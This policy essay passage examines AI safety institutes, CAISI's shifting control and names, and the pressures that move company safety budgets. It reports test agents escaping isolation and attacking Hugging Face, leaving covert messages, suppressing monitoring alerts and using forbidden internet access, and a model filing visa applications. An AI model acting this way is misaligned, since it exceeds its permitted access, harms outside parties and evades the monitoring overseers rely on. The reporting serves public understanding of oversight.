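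Nobody can say how much of the UK institute's success came from the prime minister's backing, because the money and freer hiring arrived at the same time. The institute is also vulnerable because it is part of a government department. If a prime minister lost interest in it, it could suffer as OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently did in Sutskever's absence.

### An American centre without a statute

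The American body grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has funded it but, as FedScoop notes, has never formally authorised it. The staff therefore could not cite a law establishing their role when the new administration decided what they should do.

In late May 2025 officials planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The following week Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for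 the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Letters and bills from earlier in 2026 use the name CAISI.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST has been filling in. In early November CAISI still had no permanent head.

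Control has meanwhile moved towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited the White House's science and technology chief, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the two men. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

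ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes opposing views of this move. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money. The British experience gives some support to the second view, but the UK institute kept publishing while it had influence with the prime minister.

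### The June 2026 order and the halt on reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave three agencies 60 days to design a classified process for testing models' cyber skills. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

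A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, though it could go on testing models for the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

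Testing bodies have respectable reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, and developers who had read a test could train models to pass it. But Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that powerful systems need consistent checks against safety benchmarks that the public can see and interpret. A compromise seems possible, since testers can publish a model's score without publishing the attack.

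Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI keep working and to publish its research where possible. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek help American companies avoid unsafe models. This was a shrewd defence of CAISI because Budd was asking the administration to protect something it already wanted.

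The halt was partial. In July NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and a joint report with the UK institute on another, Kimi K3. In November it released draft guidance on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). But every model evaluation NIST lists for CAISI since the 2025 renaming concerns a Chinese model. The public therefore can't tell whether CAISI had reports on American models ready or, if so, which ones the White House stopped.

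Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship. CAISI was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI Action Plan.

CAISI also had little say when the government did act against a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department didn't fully lift the restrictions until 30 June. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. Transformer reports that the outcome depended much more on a struggle between people close to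 the president, including the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary.

In an August letter, five Democratic senators listed seven government bodies, including CAISI, and asked which officials were responsible for judging a model's risk and deciding whether to restrict it (U.S. Senate, 2026). Testers would find it hard to know whom to persuade if even senators don't know who makes these decisions.

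### Did the new names narrow the work?

One view is that the new names saved both bodies. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with bipartisan support. CAISI continued testing and announced new agreements with developers in May 2026, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. A centre for "standards and innovation" is also easier for a Republican to defend than a safety institute that Biden created.

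The opposing view is that the institutes' mandates narrowed when their names changed. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A body that lobbies foreign governments for an industry may find it harder to convince them that its tests of that industry are neutral. In the UK, ministers said in 2025 that the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

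The British institute seems to have lost little besides those subjects. It still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control systems that don't, and how AI might manipulate people, so "security" covers much of what "safety" did. The case of CAISI, the American body, is more mixed. Its list of demonstrable risks doesn't include misaligned AI, but its staff have published research on models that cheat in tests, and in 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

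The latest renaming of the American testing body, CAISI, seems to have changed very little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, mostly with "SI" in place of "AI". An instruction in June, months before the renaming, imposed the limits on publishing. A legislator who wants to know whether CAISI still does safety work should therefore check who can dismiss its director and who approves its reports.

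### Access that developers can withdraw

AISI and CAISI both depend on developers' consent. The UK government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, which also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. CAISI has similar voluntary agreements. According to NIST (2026), developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none.

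Voluntary access can therefore be very good, but it can also be short. The June US order asks developers to provide covered models for "up to 30 days" before they release them to other trusted partners. That maximum is about 21 working days, roughly the EU code's reasonable minimum of 20. A developer could offer five days and still be taking part. The order also rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, and in early August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

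Testers who rely on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass it. The UK's AISI hasn't obviously held back. In July 2026 it published work on cheating by frontier models and on weaknesses in AI companies' internal monitoring, but readers can't know whether it left anything out to keep its access.

As the Fable episode suggests, a developer has a reason to show testers less if a test can lead to a sudden ban. A law compelling access would solve this for the developers it covered, but officials would then need to check that a company had handed over the right model. British testers might also get less informal help from their close contacts inside the companies.

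### Putting CAISI into law

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give CAISI a firmer basis. The one furthest along in the House is the Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill to authorise $20 million a year. The draft would keep the centre in NIST, rename it again, and require the Commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months. It would also guarantee the director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy, which would have helped CAISI in June.

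Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate in February, according to MeriTalk. It too would establish CAISI in law as part of NIST. An earlier version passed committee in 2024 but never became law. A longer House draft, the Great American AI Act, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Under that draft, CAISI would certify independent organisations to audit the largest developers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Some legislators have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State department, because Commerce's main purpose is economic growth.

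| Proposal | What it would protect | Likely cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI's existence and its place in White House discussions | access stays voluntary, and the law expires after five years |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI's existence, and NIST's special hiring powers until 2035 | testing stays mostly voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI's existence, with a role overseeing compulsory audits | harder to pass, because the draft also overrides many state AI laws |
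| Move to another department | distance from Commerce's interest in growth, and perhaps more security expertise | disruption, more secrecy and weaker links to NIST's standards work |

The drawbacks in the last row are partly guesswork, since nobody has done the study that the House bill would allow, but they are plausible. Budd described NIST's experts as a trusted resource for American developers, and companies might be more guarded with a military department. If Congress cares mainly about technical capacity, the Energy Department is the most attractive alternative because it has supercomputers and long experience of national security work.

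The House bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 experts at special rates, as high as the vice president's salary of a little under $300,000. Frontier developers can pay senior researchers several times that, but it is much higher than ordinary government pay. Fifteen people would be less than a tenth of the staff that IFP thinks CAISI needs. Obernolte proposed removing the cap on these hires but withdrew the amendment because, Roll Call reports, the right number wasn't yet clear.

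The bill might not have prevented the events of 2026. It would have made CAISI harder to abolish and let its director send findings straight to the National Security Council. But it doesn't limit the reasons for dismissing a director, so Burns could still have lost the job in four days. It also allows the director to publish evaluations but doesn't require it, and a director who fears dismissal is unlikely to publish one that the White House wants to suppress.

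The bill would also bar any government from using information a developer shares under the bill to regulate that developer's related activities. This would reassure a company worried about another sudden ban, but it could also stop officials from acting on a serious danger the company had disclosed. It is unclear from the draft whether CAISI's own test results would count as shared information.

Congress could pass a modest amendment that would at least reveal when findings are withheld. It could give CAISI the right that METR had at Anthropic to disclose that someone has removed evidence, and require the Commerce secretary to tell the science committees whenever anyone in government blocks a report.

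## Which outside pressures have moved budgets

Congress sets CAISI's budget, but outsiders who want a company to spend more on assurance usually have to make refusal more expensive for its executives. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had led companies to give responsible AI more resources. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, mostly engineers and data scientists. They sorted the motives into six groups:

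| Motive | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|
| External cues | bad press, public awareness, customers |
| Regulation | avoiding fines, preparing for stricter rules, trying to prevent them |
| Finances and company type | outside grants, the state of the economy |
| Business success | standing out from competitors, avoiding more work later |
| Culture and individuals | a chief executive whom an academic conference had inspired |
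| Effort | changes that fit into work already under way |

Every participant brought up fear of bad press. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this the most effective argument. Praise seemed to matter much less. The only notable example was an organisation that won a public ethics award and then felt obliged to live up to it.

Fear of bad press can also work against assurance. One participant's company did responsible AI work but was too afraid of criticism to discuss it publicly or build anything that would reveal it. Such a company can still pay for private tests, but it can't use them to attract customers, so its testers lose part of their business case. Wang and colleagues warn that other companies may avoid responsible AI work altogether.

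The participants described what they thought had worked, and nobody compared budgets before and after. Two of the three researchers also worked at Arthur, which sells tools for monitoring AI. The interviews are also out of date, since they mostly concerned fairness and bias and took place before the EU's AI Act became law and before AI agents had broken into other companies. Deng and colleagues' later review also found that arguments about compliance could work, though leaders still resisted costs and delays. Newer evidence comes mainly from what frontier developers did in 2026.

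### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says agents had begun leaving each other messages in a shared software service in May. An internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, later that month. When the service failed in early July, the people handling the outage didn't grasp what the messages meant. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the agents set up a new message board. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

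OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Still, gaps in coverage and unclear responsibility seem to have been bigger problems than a lack of technology.

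OpenAI made several changes afterwards:

- It stopped training the models it planned to release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.
- It required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests.
- It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, without disclosing how many.
- It began writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

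These changes in compute, staff and authority make this one of the best-documented cases of a frontier developer moving resources towards safety. According to experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the investigation alone probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. The 20% monitoring overhead applies only to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, so it is a much smaller share of the company's total compute. If the monitored work used a tenth of that total, for example, monitoring would add 2%.

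It is harder to say how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It was also worried about the hacking skills of Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

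The dates help separate the two causes. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, almost certainly because of the break-in. On 7 August, when the company concluded that Astra might be critical, it extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools, which looks like a result of the framework. The two-week pause and the staff moves could have come from either. My best guess is that the incident brought forward work that Astra would have required anyway, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

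Similar incidents led to different responses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems from test environments. In August it maintained that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The incidents differed in scale, so the comparison is rough.

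*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the break-in. If so, some staff had already made part of the case for better security and failed. The incident gave them stronger evidence, but it also made doing nothing much more embarrassing. The outside review can't show which mattered more, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

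### Customers

Thirteen of Wang and colleagues' participants mentioned customers. Health and finance companies seemed to care most about losing trust. A participant from a small company that works in hiring said it would get no customers unless small businesses and underserved communities trusted it. Seven participants said that news of other companies cutting their responsible AI teams had encouraged their own company to stand out by doing better. But another participant pointed out that nobody agrees on how much responsible AI work is enough, so a company can look responsible without doing much.

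Customers don't appear to have punished OpenAI for the break-in. Two months later, demand was so high that the company closed its $200 plan to new subscribers. That isn't very surprising, since the incident didn't harm their data or the product they were paying for.

A large buyer can put more pressure on a supplier by requiring tests in the contract. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. That creates work for the agencies' own assurance staff, but a supplier has to spend more only if the agency asks it for evidence. Procurement should work best for ordinary products with several suppliers, because the buyer can credibly go elsewhere. An agency that wants one particular frontier model has less room to bargain.

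### Insurers and investors

An insurer can make tests a condition of cover, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. As ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers began to require it, so a security chief could tell the finance department that the company would lose its insurance without it. But this control is inexpensive and easy to check, and insurers had plenty of claims to learn from, whereas they have hardly any for AI agents that escape from tests.

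Insurers can also decline the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording available for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion gives an assurance team neither money nor a list of tests to run, though in theory it strengthens the case for testing because the company keeps the whole loss.

Investors' influence is mixed. Participants in the 2023 interviews said responsible AI did better when the economy was good and suffered during hiring freezes, and one said start-ups had more freedom when they weren't trying to raise money. Participants rarely said where funding came from, but two described paying for fairness projects with outside grants from funders who weren't seeking a financial return.

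In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He presumably expected public shareholders to make those decisions harder. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the summer's events hadn't deterred them. Basu also describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, and such a warning doesn't commit them to spending anything.

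### Lawsuits

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

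The suit came three months after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, so it can't have caused them, but the threat of legal action might have contributed. Florida had sued the company in June over ChatGPT, and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers after the break-in, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

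If California wins its case against OpenAI, the ruling could affect safety spending more directly than ordinary damages would. Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The order could require specific monitoring that OpenAI would have to pay for, whereas damages would only give the company a reason to add monitoring of its own choosing.

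Earlier lawsuits changed products, but it is unclear whether they changed budgets. After parents sued OpenAI in 2025 over their teenage son's suicide, the company introduced parental controls. Bloomberg News' *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Attorney General Bonta was "encouraged" by the company's response, but he sued OpenAI 14 months later over a different danger. In 2026 Kentucky sued the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations.

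Lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for problems. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and OpenAI's research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less. One of the people interviewed in 2023 worried that even a weak lawsuit could reach discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, and expose something embarrassing.

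The threat of a lawsuit can help or hurt an assurance team. Executives find a written warning harder to ignore if it could be used against the company in court, but they may also avoid commissioning a test that could produce one. If a law requires the test, having no results becomes a legal risk too.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

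For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. A testing programme that costs €15 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of that fine by 2.5 percentage points. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the programme would need to cut the chance by 25 percentage points. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, so avoiding a fine would justify the programme only if the maximum fine were otherwise certain.

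The act doesn't specify how much a developer must spend on safety. The voluntary code of practice comes closer because signatories promise management oversight of resources, but it sets no minimum, so a regulator who thinks 6% of research compute is too little for safety can't cite a required amount. The code mainly helps a safety team by letting it ask for the allocation to go on the board's agenda. New York's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers are a little stronger. They require the board to confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources, which gives directors a good reason to ask the security chief whether it has.

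The act's rules for high-risk systems, which include tools for sorting job applications, address authority more directly. Once they apply, an organisation using such a tool must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The retailer's testers had the competence but not the authority. This rule wouldn't by itself have given them power over the October launch, because it covers oversight of a tool already in use.

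American state laws concentrate on disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life, and must not punish employees who report serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports. Companies need staff to investigate incidents and write these reports, but neither law sets the size of the team. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, so executives may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

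The most visible effect of the Californian and European laws at OpenAI so far is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices match the rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. The slowdown on Astra resulted from the voluntary framework.

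### Whether mandates buy paperwork

Critics of mandates argue that companies will pay for forms and certificates instead of safety. If most employers can avoid a mandate, it may not produce even the paperwork. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18. The other 373 hadn't necessarily broken the law, because employers can decide for themselves that a tool falls outside it, for example if a person has enough say in the decision.

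European privacy law has been better at creating posts than at securing budgets for them. It requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, provide the necessary resources, and let the officer report to the highest level of management. It also bars them from dismissing the officer for doing the job. Regulators surveyed organisations and officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the right skills and clear duties, but regulators found that some lacked resources or independence.

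There is also evidence that disclosure alone can reduce harm. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states that adopted disclosure laws at different times and found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to notify customers of a breach, or customers may have protected themselves after being notified.

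A badly designed law can hinder assurance. Five participants in the 2023 interviews described legal pressure, real or imagined, that hampered their work. Some rules restrict collecting sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that testers need to measure bias. One participant worked around such a rule by collecting pronouns instead of gender. Others warned that applying the same requirement everywhere would waste effort on low-risk systems.

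There is a real risk that outside pressure produces only paperwork, but it depends largely on what a company has to record. An audit certificate doesn't show whether anyone acted on the audit. A yearly count of the releases testers wanted to delay and the releases executives did delay would be just as bureaucratic but much more informative.

### The White House Accord

Companies also make public commitments that the law doesn't require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grew out of voluntary promises the company made in 2023, when it also promised 20% of its compute to Superalignment. The compute pledge was too vague to check, but the framework specified an action and what would trigger it, so in August 2026 people could tell whether OpenAI was keeping its word. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also seems to have rested on a standard it had set in advance.

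The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a newer and looser commitment. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it on 29 September 2026, after a run of safety failures at several of these companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control it calls for. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

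In October the administration's AI task force adopted a charter and told the companies to report incidents. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports:

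| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety | its size, budget and power to stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor | what the auditor can see, and when the work must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | announce a process for introducing internal controls | which "critical areas" the controls will cover |
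| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls | who decides whether the standards are good enough |
| 31 January 2027 | aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | what happens if it doesn't meet, or finds a failure |

The missing definition of "critical areas" comes from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). By early December none of the deadlines had passed, and the agreement had produced a timetable but no confirmed new staff, audits or standards.

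Some companies may meet the December deadlines cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams and work with outside evaluators, so they could comply largely by giving existing staff new titles. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, may have to hire more people. To find out whether the accord moved any budgets, an outsider would need figures for each company's safety staff and compute from before September 2026 and from some time in 2027.

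The January board meeting may help safety teams more than the new auditors do, at least at first. The committee will want to know whether the company is complying, and the safety team will probably have to supply much of the answer. A safety lead who needs two engineers and more compute should try to include that request in the same board papers.
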